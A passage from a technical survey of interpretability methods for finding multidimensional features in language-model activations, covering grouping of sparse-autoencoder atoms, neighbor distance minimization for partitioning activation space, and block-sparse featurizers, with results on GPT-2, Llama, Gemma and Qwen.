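Engels and colleagues used the angles between atoms to reassemble such pieces. When many atoms tile a circle, each has neighbours that point in nearly the same direction, so links between neighbours can join the whole circle together, even though atoms on opposite sides point in opposite directions. The procedure has three steps:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between every pair of atoms, and cluster the atoms so that similar ones end up in the same group.
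2. For each group, run many activations through the autoencoder and set the code entries of all other atoms to zero. The decoder then returns only the group's contribution to each activation. Activations for which no atom in the group is active are left out.
3. Find the principal components of these reconstructions, which are the directions in which they vary most. Plot them and look for a shape, or calculate the separability and mixture scores.

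Engels and colleagues first tried this on artificial data in ten dimensions, where every point lay on one of two circles in perpendicular planes. They trained an autoencoder with 64 atoms and set the clustering algorithm to find two groups. The groups matched the two planes, and the reconstructions recovered both circles almost exactly.

They then took a published autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 small and divided its roughly 25,000 atoms into 1,000 groups. In plots of about 500 groups, they found three striking circles: the days of the week, the months, and the years of the 20th century. To check whether they could have found the circles from the scores alone, they ranked all 1,000 groups by the separability index multiplied by one minus the mixture index. Days came 9th, years 15th and months 28th, so someone who checked only the top 20 would have missed the months. The ranking is somewhat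 fragile, since months dropped to 105th when the researchers combined the same two scores differently.

The autoencoder for layer 8 of Mistral 7B had 65,536 atoms, too many for the same clustering algorithm. Engels and colleagues instead linked each atom to the two atoms most similar to it, removed links with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and treated each connected set as a group. This gave about 2,700 groups, and they inspected about 2,000. Days and months appeared again, along with related words that the researchers had not specified. "Weekend" lay between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January. No other group was both obviously interesting and clearly irreducible.

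Inspecting some 2,500 groups turned up only five circles, and Engels and colleagues said they did not know why. They suggested four possibilities: they might have failed to interpret some high-scoring groups, most multidimensional features might have more than two dimensions, the clustering might be too weak, or there might be few such features to find.

The clustering may be unreliable. On an ideal circle with seven evenly spaced atoms, neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a threshold of 0.5 groups them together. With five atoms, the similarity is 0.31 and the same threshold separates them. The method therefore works only if the autoencoder has placed enough atoms around the circle. Lowering the threshold can merge groups that should stay separate, because a single link is enough to join them. When Engels and colleagues varied the threshold, the weekday group appeared only in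 a middle range. Below this range all the atoms merged into one group, and above it each atom formed its own group.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues describe the best case for how an autoencoder represents a manifold, which they call capture. A small, fixed group of atoms reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a chosen error. The group can have no more atoms than the rank of the manifold's subspace, so a circle gets two. The same atoms are active everywhere on the manifold, and only their weights change.

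In a toy experiment, Engels and colleagues gave an autoencoder only two atoms to represent a circle. Two atoms with non-negative weights can reach only the wedge between them, so the autoencoder learned a constant offset that shifted the wedge until it contained the whole circle. With ten atoms, the offset fell to about zero, the atoms spread out around the circle, and only some of them were active for each point.

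Tiling can take two forms. In shattering, each atom covers its own region and few are active together, as with one atom for each weekday. In dilution, several atoms are active at every point, and the set changes gradually along the manifold, so neighbouring points share many atoms but no small group accounts for the whole manifold. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* gives an example from a language model in which one atom is active for cold weather and another for extreme heat, each describing only part of a single temperature scale.

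All three arrangements can reconstruct activations accurately, so a low reconstruction error doesn't show which of them an autoencoder has learned.

### When a few atoms are enough

Bhalla and colleagues proved that capture follows from three conditions. For a manifold in a subspace of k dimensions, they are:

- The dictionary contains k atoms that span exactly this subspace.
- No two atoms in the dictionary are too similar. The absolute value of their cosine similarity must stay below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a circle and 1/5 for a manifold of rank three.
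- The autoencoder reconstructs points on the manifold with a small error.

Under these conditions, the k atoms alone can rebuild the manifold with an error of the same order as the original error. This is because atoms outside the group are too different from those inside it to replace them, so the outside atoms' weights must be small.

The theorem does not guarantee that training will produce such a dictionary. Even seven atoms around a circle break the second condition, since neighbours have a similarity of 0.62. The proof also assumes that the code is chosen by an idealised search that picks atoms one at a time, instead of by the single pass of a trained encoder. The theorem therefore describes what a good dictionary would allow, and the researchers ran experiments to find out what autoencoders do.

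In one experiment, researchers built artificial data from eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and line segments, with six versions of each. They placed these 48 manifolds at random in 128 dimensions and made each data point by adding together points from four of them. They trained autoencoders with 512 atoms on two million of these sums, allowing between 3 and 25 atoms to be active at a time. For each manifold, they then picked the few atoms that best explained its true contribution and measured how much of that contribution those atoms rebuilt.

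Capture was best when about four atoms were active. With fewer, unrelated manifolds shared atoms, and with more, redundant atoms were active at each point, which caused dilution. Even the best setting could not have captured everything, because four of these manifolds together take up between ten and eleven dimensions on average, and four active atoms span only four. The best number of active atoms also depended on the number of manifolds in each sum, which the researchers chose but which is unknown in a language model.

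Bhalla and colleagues then trained autoencoders of five designs on activations from layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They compared the autoencoders on nine concepts for which they had labelled prompts, such as colors, ages, temperatures and years. As they used more atoms to reconstruct a manifold, the reconstruction kept improving until the number of atoms was well above the manifold's rank, then levelled off. The researchers classified the autoencoders as diluted, since these had neither captured the manifolds nor cleanly shattered them. For the concept of years, most of the autoencoders had some atoms that activated for years ending in a particular digit and others that carried information about the decade.

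Dilution may also explain why two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model learn different atoms. Bhalla and colleagues found little agreement between the directions in different autoencoders, but strong agreement when they compared the codes only for points on one manifold. Many different sets of atoms can tile the same circle. This suggests that groups of atoms will be more stable than single atoms, provided that the groups can be found.

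### Grouping atoms by when they are active

An atom's direction does not reliably show which group it belongs to. Under capture, the atoms that span a subspace may be almost perpendicular, and under tiling, atoms for distant parts of a manifold may point in different directions. Bhalla and colleagues therefore grouped atoms by their patterns of activity. Atoms for the same manifold should either be active together or exclude one another, depending on how the autoencoder has divided the manifold.

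Simple counts of how often atoms are active together are misleading, however. An atom that is active almost everywhere coincides with every other atom. Two atoms may also coincide only because both are linked to a third, such as one for a common topic. To remove these effects, the researchers used the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets as many interacting parts that each point up or down.

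For each activation, the code is reduced to binary values, with sᵢ equal to 1 if atom i is active, however strongly, and −1 if it isn't.

**Fit the model.** It gives each pattern of activity s the probability

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ),

where the first sum runs over all pairs of atoms. The number hᵢ accounts for how often atom i is active in general. The coupling Jᵢⱼ measures the direct connection between atoms i and j, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent once the states of all other atoms are known. Calculating the probabilities directly would mean adding up every possible pattern, and even 512 atoms have 2⁵¹² of them. The researchers instead chose the values that best predict each atom's state from the states of the others.

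**Find groups.** They ignored the signs of the couplings and applied the Louvain algorithm, which divides a network into communities with strong internal links.

If a group of atoms represents a manifold, a few principal components should account for most of the variation in its codes. To see the manifold's shape, one can rebuild activations from the group's atoms alone, as Engels and colleagues did. When Bhalla and colleagues compared methods on days and colors, they got the most faithful picture by projecting the original activations onto the subspace that the atoms span. Projection doesn't use the codes, so errors in them don't affect the picture.

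A case with just two atoms shows why couplings can detect tiling when ordinary correlations miss it. Suppose that each atom is active on 10 per cent of tokens. If they are independent, they are both active on 1 per cent. With no other atoms to take into account, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of the odds ratio:

| Tokens on which both are active | Correlation between the two states | Coupling J |
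|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.44 | 0.71 |
| 1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | −0.10 | −0.63 |

Atoms that nearly always exclude each other have a correlation close to zero because both are off most of the time, but their coupling is almost as strong as that of atoms that often coincide. Ignoring the signs of the couplings lets the same algorithm find both captured manifolds, where most couplings are positive, and shattered ones, where most are negative.

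Exclusion is harder to detect when atoms are rarely active. Two independent atoms that are each active on one token in a thousand should both be active on about one token in a million, so it takes many millions of tokens to tell independence from exclusion.

Diluted manifolds are the most difficult case because they have both positive and negative couplings and do not form well-defined communities. The researchers added the check on principal components for this reason. They found that autoencoders for language models are mostly diluted, so the method is least reliable where people would normally use it. On the artificial data, the couplings separated the manifolds most clearly when about 8 to 16 atoms were active, which is more than was best for capture.

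### What the couplings found in Llama

To compare ways of grouping atoms, Bhalla and colleagues used labelled data to choose the top three atoms for each of three manifolds (colors, days and temperature), then calculated five measures of similarity between these nine atoms. Ising couplings clearly separated the three manifolds, and so did a much simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is. Cosine similarity and the correlation between activation strengths did not. This is good evidence against grouping by direction, but the test is small and does not show that the Ising model is worth the extra effort over the simpler measure.

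The search used an autoencoder with 32,768 atoms, which form about 537 million pairs. On average, 64 atoms were active. Three of the manifolds already known from labelled prompts, temperature, colors and political bias, appeared as separate communities with a coherent shape. The best example of what the unsupervised approach can add is a previously unknown manifold that represents uncertainty in scientific contexts, from precise measurements to error and imprecision.

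The known manifolds also have independent support, because their shapes agree with those from labelled prompts. The uncertainty manifold lacks this support, and its interpretation depends on people recognising what the examples in the group have in common.

### Groups that merge, blur or arise by chance

The clearest danger is that two concepts end up in one group because they often occur together. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) clustered about 16,000 atoms from Gemma-2-2B by joint activity. With two groups, one was mostly active on code and mathematics and the other on English text. With three, the English group split mainly into one for short messages and dialogue and one for long scientific papers. These groups match types of document rather than single features, partly because the paper used very few groups and counted two atoms as coinciding if both were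 active anywhere in the same 256 tokens. But atoms in the same group also tended to point in similar directions, so combining joint activity with direction would not necessarily separate a topic from a feature.

Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested how well regrouping works on artificial data with 128 known features, half of them straight and half curved. They trained a sparse autoencoder and grouped its atoms by two methods. When features occurred independently, the groups recovered 60 and 65 per cent of the variance in the features' true contributions, compared with 36 per cent for single atoms. When some features tended to occur together, the groups' figures fell to 41 and 59 per cent, while a method that learns subspaces directly stayed at 77 per cent.

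The grouping method that lost less used partial correlations. Like Ising couplings, these measure the connection between two atoms after accounting for the others. Accounting for other atoms therefore seems to prevent much of the merging. It cannot prevent all of it, because distinct concepts may be directly associated, as months and years are in dates. A shared cause can also create a false coupling if no atom represents it. Jerpelea and Ananthram had earlier tried atom correlations and an Ising-style analysis on their own vision-model autoencoders, "without great success".

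Atoms that belong to more than one manifold cause a different problem. Suppose an atom responds to numbers ending in seven, whether they are years or ages. It will be coupled to both the atoms for years and the atoms for ages, but the Louvain algorithm must put it in one group. Either the other group loses part of its manifold, or the shared atom causes the algorithm to merge the two groups. Bhalla and colleagues say that these mixed-selectivity atoms muddle the signal, and they describe recovering manifolds after training as "possible but unreliable".

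Some groups may also look meaningful by chance. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) clustered the 16,384 atoms of an autoencoder for Gemma-2-9B into groups that each span a low-dimensional subspace. He looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, in which each corner would stand for one possible state of the text and the points between them for the model's uncertainty about which state applies. Thirteen groups had a suitable shape, but so did three groups of randomly chosen atoms that he put through the same checks.

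Levinson's main concern was that atoms tiling a region could produce such a shape without the model representing any mixture of states. If so, position within the shape should predict the model's next token no better than the best single atom does. In five of the thirteen groups, position predicted better, either near the corners or in the interior. None of the random groups passed this test. A second test pushed activations towards a chosen corner and checked whether the text changed accordingly. It was less informative, because random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36 and the real groups that qualified for it scored between 0.12 and 0.42. Only one group, apparently related to grammatical person, did well on both tests. A recognisable shape is therefore weak evidence by itself, including for groups that researchers pick out by looking at plots.

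Finally, regrouping cannot restore what the autoencoder has left out. Bhalla and colleagues searched Llama with an autoencoder that accounted for 85.8 per cent of the variance in the activations, so a feature that exists only in the remainder has no atoms to group. They call the approach "a workaround, not a solution". Goodfire is developing autoencoders designed to find manifolds during training.

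## Can the activation space be partitioned into independent subspaces?

One can divide the activation space itself into subspaces instead of assembling them from an autoencoder's atoms. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbor distance minimization, a method that does this using only activations. It rotates the space and splits the coordinates into blocks, so that every dimension belongs to exactly one subspace and the subspaces are orthogonal. Ideally, each subspace holds one kind of information, such as the previous token or the position in the text, and shares as little information as possible with the others.

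### Features that exclude each other

The method is based on a hypothesis about superposition. Elhage and colleagues found that a small network stores features at oblique angles when each is rarely active. Huang and Hahn argue that whether the features occur together matters more. Interference between two overlapping features causes little harm if they never occur together. If they often do, they can partly cancel each other, so training should push them towards being at right angles to each other.

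Suppose that features come in groups, where at most one feature in a group is active at a time and features from different groups occur independently. Each group should then get its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, with the group's features in superposition inside it. Huang and Hahn think that such groups are common. For example, if the previous token is "the", it can't be any other token, and if the subject of a sentence is Alice, it isn't Bob. A group resembles a variable in a computer program, and its features are the variable's possible values.

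To test the idea, they trained the same kind of small network to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and recover them. The features formed two groups of 20. In each sample, each group had a 75 per cent chance of containing one active feature. After training, directions from different groups were always at right angles, while directions within a group overlapped. Each group took up five dimensions.

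The separation depended on how often the groups were active together and on how many dimensions the network had. When each group was active in 75 per cent of samples, both were active in 56 per cent. At 25 per cent, both were active in only 6 per cent, and their directions began to overlap. In a test with four groups of 5, 15, 5 and 15 features, ten dimensions were too few to keep all the groups separate, and the network superposed the two larger ones. Groups may often overlap in language models too, because many features are rare and the models may have more groups than they can store at right angles.

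Huang and Hahn compare each group to one of the irreducible features that Engels and colleagues defined, but the comparison is loose. Mutually exclusive features that lie along separate lines in a plane form a mixture, and the definition of an irreducible feature rules out mixtures. The groups are a broader category because they are sets of features that depend on each other, whether those features lie on a circle or on separate lines.

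### Why the right partition brings neighbours closer

A three-dimensional example shows how activations alone can reveal the groups. Three features lie in the xy plane, and two lie on the z axis, one pointing up and one down. Every data point is the sum of one feature from each group. The points lie on three lines from the origin when projected onto the xy plane, but they fill an area when projected onto the xz plane, because that plane mixes the two groups and any value of x can occur with any value of z.

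Suppose that the three features in the plane are 120 degrees apart, with one along the x axis, and that all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely. With 3,000 points, the average distance from a point to its nearest neighbour is roughly as follows:

| Partition | In the plane | On the remaining axis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy and z | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| xz and y | 0.0149 | 0.0003 | 0.0152 |

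The wrong partition gives a total about 18 times as large. This ratio grows with the number of points, since ten times as many points shrink the gaps on a line by a factor of ten but the gaps in an area by a factor of only about three. The argument also works for a circle, because a circle is a curve that leaves most of its plane empty.

### The objective

The method learns an orthogonal matrix R, which can rotate and reflect the space but cannot stretch it. Each training step has three parts:

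1. Multiply the activations by R and cut the resulting coordinates into S blocks, one for each subspace.
2. In each block, find every activation's nearest neighbour. An activation can have a different neighbour in each block.
3. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce the distances to these neighbours.

In symbols, the method minimises

(1/N) Σₛ Σₙ dist(ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾, ĥₙ*⁽ˢ⁾), subject to RᵀR = I,

where ĥₙ⁽ˢ⁾ is block s of the rotated activation n, and n* is its nearest neighbour in that block. The constraint is essential, because a matrix that could shrink the space would reduce every distance to zero.

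There is also a justification from information theory, which does not require features to fall into neat groups. Distances to nearest neighbours provide an estimate of entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. The total correlation of the subspaces is

C = H(X₁) + … + H(X_S) − H(X₁, …, X_S),

where H is entropy and Xₛ is the content of subspace s. It is zero exactly when the subspaces are independent. A rotation does not change the last term, the entropy of the whole space, so lowering the entropy of the separate subspaces makes them less dependent on each other. The link to neighbor distance minimization is only approximate, because the entropy estimate uses the logarithms of the distances. Huang and Hahn left the logarithm out after finding that it did not help.

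### How merging produces different sizes

Gradient descent can improve the rotation, but it can't determine the number or size of the subspaces. The method therefore starts with small subspaces of equal size and merges those that remain dependent. After an initial period of training, it regularly estimates the mutual information between every pair of subspaces and divides it by the pair's combined dimension, since larger subspaces can share more information. It then merges the pairs with the highest scores above a threshold, up to one pair for every eight subspaces. Merging doesn't change R, but the method then searches for neighbours in the joint subspace. Training stops when no pair is above the threshold.

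In the small network with four groups and 12 dimensions, the method started with six planes, and after training each plane held features from only one group. Two pairs of planes had scores of 0.55 and 0.49, while all other pairs scored below 0.03. Merging each of those two pairs gave two four-dimensional subspaces and left two planes, which matched the network's real structure.

For the network with 40 features, the method found two six-dimensional subspaces, each containing one group almost perfectly. Each group needed only five dimensions, but the subspaces together have to fill all 12, so a subspace's size is not a reliable estimate of the rank of its contents. With 160 features in 32 dimensions and 400 in 64, the results were close to the truth but imperfect, because the rotation sometimes got stuck with two groups mixed in one subspace. In these small networks, the researchers regularly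 scrambled pairs of bad subspaces to free it, but this became less effective as the networks grew.

For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Huang and Hahn started with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each. Merging reduced these to between 11 and 13 per layer, and the largest had 192 dimensions. Training took about two hours per layer on one H100 graphics processor. They tried repeatedly splitting the space instead of merging, but this took longer and worked no better.

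### Five tests in GPT-2

The true groups in a language model are unknown, so Huang and Hahn used two tasks for which earlier research had worked out how GPT-2 Small finds the answer. In one, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In the other, it completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a year later than 1732. Huang and Hahn therefore knew what information the model must hold at certain layers and tokens. They ran an altered prompt, for example with the names swapped, and copied its activation into the original run one subspace at a time. If one subspace holds the relevant information, copying it should change the answer, and copying any other should have little effect.

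The same test makes less sense for single atoms of a sparse autoencoder. Suppose one atom represents "the previous token is John" and another represents "the previous token is Mary". Copying only the Mary atom from the altered run would leave the John atom active, so the activation would indicate both names. Copying a whole subspace avoids this problem because it replaces one value with another.

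To measure how concentrated the effects were, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |Δᵢ − Δⱼ| / (2S Σᵢ Δᵢ),

where Δᵢ is the effect of copying subspace i. If all subspaces have the same effect, G is 0. If only one of 13 subspaces has any effect, G is 12/13, or 0.92. In the test on years, copying one 64-dimensional subspace lowered the probability of a valid year by 29.7 percentage points. The next largest effect was 5.4 points, and none of the others exceeded 1.9, which gives a coefficient of 0.72. From examples like this, the researchers judged that anything above 0.6 was satisfactory.

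A bad partition could also get a high score by putting almost everything into one huge subspace. The researchers therefore calculated the coefficient in three ways: from the raw effects, from the effects divided by each subspace's dimension, and from the effects divided by each subspace's activation variance. Averaged over the five tests and all three measures, neighbor distance minimization scored 0.71. Clusters of autoencoder atoms scored 0.56, two partitions based on principal components scored 0.32 and 0.38, and a random partition scored 0.21.

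| Information | Raw effect: neighbor distance | Raw effect: atom clusters | Mean of three measures: neighbor distance | Mean of three measures: atom clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| Subject's position, layer 6 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Subject's position, layer 8 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Subject's name, layer 8 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
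| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.63 |

On raw effects, the atom clusters did better in both tests at layer 8, and the two methods were almost equal on average, at 0.69 and 0.68. Nearly all of neighbor distance minimization's advantage therefore comes from correcting for dimension and variance. This suggests that the clusters concentrated the information about as well, but in subspaces that were larger or contained more variance. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the clusters because they do not naturally form a partition. To make one, the researchers had to take the clusters in order and remove from each the directions that earlier clusters had used.

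Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings and reported the one that did best on these same tests. All but two scored above 0.56, so this selection doesn't explain the method's lead over the atom clusters. But although the training is unsupervised, they selected the settings using known mechanisms, which would not be available for a new model. The average for the best settings also fell from 0.71 to 0.61 when they trained on activations from a different collection of text.

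Any test of this kind can also mislead, because copying a subspace can change a model's answer through a pathway that is normally inactive (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*). Huang and Hahn reply that the example in that paper involves two highly dependent subspaces, which their own objective would avoid.

### Reading a subspace through similar inputs

To find out what a subspace contains, Huang and Hahn project one token's activation onto it. They then search about 1.2 million stored activations for projections that point in nearly the same direction, usually with a cosine similarity of at least 0.85, and look for what the matching inputs share. For the word "a" in a text about software licences, the matches in one subspace of layer 4 were all the word "a". In another, they all followed the word "under". In a third, they were all near position 118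 in their texts, and in a fourth, they came from texts about licences or permission.

The researchers interpreted all 11 subspaces of this layer in this way:

| Apparent content | Number of subspaces | Total dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and its immediate context | 5 | 512 |
| Repetition of a token | 1 | 64 |
| Previous token | 1 | 64 |
| Position in the text | 1 | 32 |
| Topic | 1 | 32 |
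| Unclear | 2 | 64 |

The subspaces are only relatively independent. Two-thirds of the dimensions belong to five subspaces whose content overlaps. For the token "John", one of these represents the exact name, while another represents a first name in a context with other names. The merging rule allows this much overlap because the amount of shared information needed to merge two subspaces grows with their dimension. At the chosen threshold of 0.04, two 128-dimensional subspaces can share an estimated 10.2 nats without merging, which is enough to distinguish about 28,000 equally likely alternatives.

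A subspace's meaning can also change between inputs. The repetition subspace groups inputs by whether a fairly uncommon token has appeared before, but without such repetition, it groups them by the current token. The researchers suspect that the partition has mixed two variables, or that the subspace returns to a default state when the pattern is absent.

Four of the 13 subspaces at layer 9 had no clear interpretation either, and all four had only 32 dimensions. The model may still use such subspaces. In one of the unclear subspaces at layer 4, nearly all activations point in the same direction and differ mainly in length. A similar subspace at layer 8 had the largest effect in the test on the subject's position, 2.31 compared with 0.78 for the next largest. A search based on cosine similarity cannot explain a subspace that carries its information in the length of its activations, because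 cosine similarity ignores length.

### Recalled and copied answers in larger models

For larger models, Huang and Hahn wrote prompts that contradict what the model knows. One prompt states that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature and later asks the model to complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from its training. They used only laureates whose prizes the model could name correctly, 552 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 719 for Gemma-2-2B.

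They altered the prompts in two ways. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name prevents recall, but the model can still copy. Replacing only the first mention disrupts copying, because the name at the end no longer matches the one in the earlier sentence, but the model can still recall the prize. They then copied subspaces from each altered prompt into the original run, at all token positions.

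Qwen normally gave the copied answer about 60 per cent of the time. When the researchers replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional subspace at layer 11 with those from the prompt that prevents recall, this rose to 100 per cent. Using the contents from the prompt that disrupts copying made no difference. A 64-dimensional subspace affected copying but not recall. Layer 9 of Gemma also had subspaces that strongly affected only copying or only recall. In partitions based on a random rotation, principal components or the model's original coordinates, subspaces that affected copying tended to affect recall too.

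Cutting Qwen's original coordinates into blocks already produced many nearly independent subspaces. These subspaces did not separate recall from copying, so statistical independence alone does not ensure that subspaces have different functions.

Nobody has worked out how these two models find the answer, so the experiment doesn't show exactly what the subspaces contain. They might hold the answer itself or something that helps retrieve it, such as the person's identity. Similar inputs suggest that Qwen's 256-dimensional subspace holds information the model has learned about the name at the current token. Another subspace that affects recall seems to hold information about the last person identified. At the first name "Kenneth", which isn't enough to identify anyone, it still held the previous laureate's field.

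### Independent subspace analysis

The problem of dividing data into independent subspaces is much older than language models. Independent component analysis separates mixed signals, such as several voices in one recording, by looking for directions along which the data's values are as independent as possible. Independent subspace analysis allows each source to have several dimensions. In *Emergence of Phase- and Shift-Invariant Features by Decomposition of Natural Images*, Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) looked for subspaces in which the lengths of the projections were as independent as possible. The length in a subspace then indicated that a visual pattern was present, and it changed little when the pattern shifted slightly, much like the response of complex cells in the visual cortex. This is close to Modell and colleagues' distinction between a feature's presence and its position on a manifold.

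Several parts of neighbor distance minimization have precedents in this field. Póczos and Lőrincz (2005) used distances between neighbors for the same purpose in *Independent Subspace Analysis Using k-Nearest Neighborhood Distances*. *Independent Process Analysis without A Priori Dimensional Information* handles subspaces of unknown size by first finding coordinates that are as independent as possible, then grouping those that remain dependent. *Undercomplete Blind Subspace Deconvolution* proves that, under certain conditions, grouping these coordinates correctly solves the whole problem, even if the subspaces have different sizes. Huang and Hahn's merging step is similar, but it starts with blocks of coordinates and continues to adjust the rotation after each merge.

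The older methods first whiten the data, transforming them so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. After whitening, a rotation can separate independent sources even if they originally met at oblique angles. Huang and Hahn instead rotate the activations without whitening them. This preserves the distances in the model's own space, but it means their method can fully separate two groups only if the model has stored them at right angles.

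Other researchers test whether subspaces are orthogonal. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) predicts from theory that transformers represent conditionally independent factors of their data in orthogonal subspaces. It checks this by identifying a subspace for each factor and measuring how much the subspaces overlap. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) tries to separate two functions of a network by reordering the coordinates, rotating them, or applying a general invertible matrix. If only the general matrix works, the functions occupy subspaces at oblique angles. Both tests require researchers to choose the factors or functions in advance.

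### What a single partition leaves out

The smallest subspaces are much larger than the features in the earlier examples. Merging started at 32 dimensions in GPT-2, 64 in Qwen and 72 in Gemma, whereas the weekday circle needs only two or three. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that models may store variables with few values, such as sentiment, in tiny subspaces that their partitions can't isolate.

Starting with smaller subspaces might not solve this problem. The names of weekdays exclude each other, but as current tokens they also exclude every other word. Under the method's premise, "Tuesday" and "jam" therefore belong to the same group, and the best partition would put the weekday circle inside a larger subspace for the current token, where someone would still have to find it. Huang and Hahn suggest a hierarchy in which nearly independent subspaces divide further into parts that depend more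 on each other.

The same partition applies to every token of every input, so researchers could inspect a model's weights to see which subspaces an attention head reads from and writes to, without analysing each prompt separately. But a feature that appears once in a thousand tokens must either have dimensions permanently reserved for it or share them with other features.

Dalili and Mahdavi start from a looser assumption. Their model of activations allows many more subspaces than would fit at right angles, as long as only a few are active at once and no two are too similar. They require the number of active subspaces to be less than ½(1 + 1/μ), where μ is the largest dot product between unit vectors from two different subspaces. With μ = 0.1, up to five subspaces can be active at once. In a partition, the dimensions of all the subspaces must add up to exactly d, so GPT-2 Small has room for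 at most 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions.

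## Can subspaces be learned directly when several are active at once?

A partition can hold only a limited number of subspaces, because each one keeps its dimensions for every input. Block-sparse methods remove this limit by using the main idea of the sparse autoencoder. They learn a large collection of small subspaces, called blocks, which may overlap, and rebuild each activation from only a few of them. The coordinates within an active block can take any value. For the word "Tuesday", a weekday block would be active, and its coordinates would give the day's place on the circle. If training works as intended, the blocks are the features' subspaces, so there is no need to regroup atoms afterwards.

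### Counting blocks instead of coordinates

The idea comes from statistics. In a regression, a factor such as region needs several coefficients, one for each category. The ordinary lasso penalises each coefficient's absolute value, so it may keep some of a factor's coefficients and drop others. Yuan and Lin developed the group lasso in *Model selection and estimation in regression with grouped variables* (2006). This method penalises the length of each factor's vector of coefficients, so a factor stays in the model or drops out as a whole.

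Fel and colleagues apply the same principle to activations in what they call block-sparse featurizers. Block g has a matrix D_g, whose b columns span its subspace, and a code z_g of b numbers. The reconstruction is the sum of the blocks' contributions, x̂ = Σ D_g z_g. The ideal code minimises

½‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (number of blocks with z_g ≠ 0).

This expression follows from a simple model of how activations arise. Suppose that each feature is independently present with a small probability p, and that the activations contain Gaussian noise with variance σ². When a feature is present, all positions within a ball of volume V in its subspace are equally likely. The most probable code then minimises the expression, with λ = σ² log(V(1 − p)/p). Each active block adds the same penalty, and its position within the ball adds none because all positions are equally likely.

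To decide which blocks are active, a method needs one number for the strength of each block. Fel and colleagues use the norm ‖z_g‖ because the axes inside a subspace are arbitrary. Rotating the columns of D_g, with a matching rotation of z_g, doesn't change the block's contribution. Only the norm and functions of it stay the same under every such rotation. Every day on the ideal weekday circle has a norm of 1, so a penalty that depends only on the norm removes the standard autoencoder's incentive to give each day its own atom.

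For the same reason, the featurizers have no ReLU. Setting negative coordinates to zero would restrict each block to a wedge of its subspace, and the position of the wedge would depend on the choice of axes.

### Three ways to choose the active blocks

Finding the best set of blocks exactly is infeasible. There are about 10⁵⁴ ways to choose 20 blocks from 4,096, for example. Fel and colleagues therefore tried three approximations, each needing only one pass through an encoder. In the formulas, Πₖ keeps the k blocks with the largest norms and sets the rest to zero.

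- **Vanilla:** z = Πₖ(Wx + c). The encoder W, the offset c and the decoder D are all free to learn, except that a limit on the size of each D_g stops a block from gaining strength merely by rescaling.
- **Grassmannian:** z = Πₖ(γDᵀx). The encoder is the decoder transposed, and the columns within each block are perpendicular and have length one. The single learned number γ corrects the overall scale. The name refers to the mathematical space whose points are subspaces.
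- **Group lasso:** z_g = max(1 − θ_g/‖u_g‖, 0) · u_g, where u = Wx + c. Each block has a learned threshold θ_g. Blocks with norms below it become zero, and the others shrink towards zero without changing direction. The number of active blocks can vary from input to input.

All three learn by minimising the reconstruction error. The group lasso variant adds a penalty on the sum of the blocks' norms, which the researchers applied only while too many blocks were active. An auxiliary loss also trains the runner-up blocks to reconstruct what the selected ones have missed, so that rarely used blocks can also learn.

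### One encoding step

In this example, a Grassmannian featurizer with γ = 1 has three blocks and keeps two of them. The activation is x = (0.623, 0.782, −0.8, −0.6). Its first two coordinates are the Tuesday point on the weekday circle, and the other two come from a second feature.

| Block | Its two directions | Code | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Coordinates 1 and 2 | (0.623, 0.782) | 1.00 |
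| B | Coordinates 3 and 4 | (−0.8, −0.6) | 1.00 |
| C | Halfway between 1 and 3, and halfway between 2 and 4 | (−0.13, 0.13) | 0.18 |

Each entry of the code is the dot product of x with one of the block's directions. The featurizer keeps A and B, and their contributions add up to exactly x. A ReLU would have set both entries of B to zero and lost the second feature. If the group lasso encoder produced the same three vectors, a threshold of 0.2 would also remove C. It would multiply the other two codes by 0.8, which moves Tuesday's point closer to the origin without changing its angle.

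Overlap between blocks can make the featurizer keep the wrong one. If the second feature had contributed (0.3, 0.4) instead, block C would have had the largest norm, 1.06, although neither feature belongs to it. The featurizer would have kept C and A and dropped B, whose norm would have been 0.5. Unit vectors from A and C can have a dot product of 0.71. With that much overlap, the condition that Dalili and Mahdavi assume for identifying active subspaces allows only one subspace to be active.

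A trained block's norm shows how strongly its concept is present at each token or image patch. The block's learned axes have no meaning of their own, so Fel and colleagues find what varies within the concept by collecting the block's contributions over many inputs and computing their principal components.

### Recovering known shapes

Fel and colleagues first tested the featurizers on artificial data. They placed 64 line segments and 64 curved shapes, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, at random in 128 dimensions. Each of 300,000 training samples was the sum of points from four of these shapes. The shapes' subspaces have about 237 dimensions in total, so no partition of the space could separate them all.

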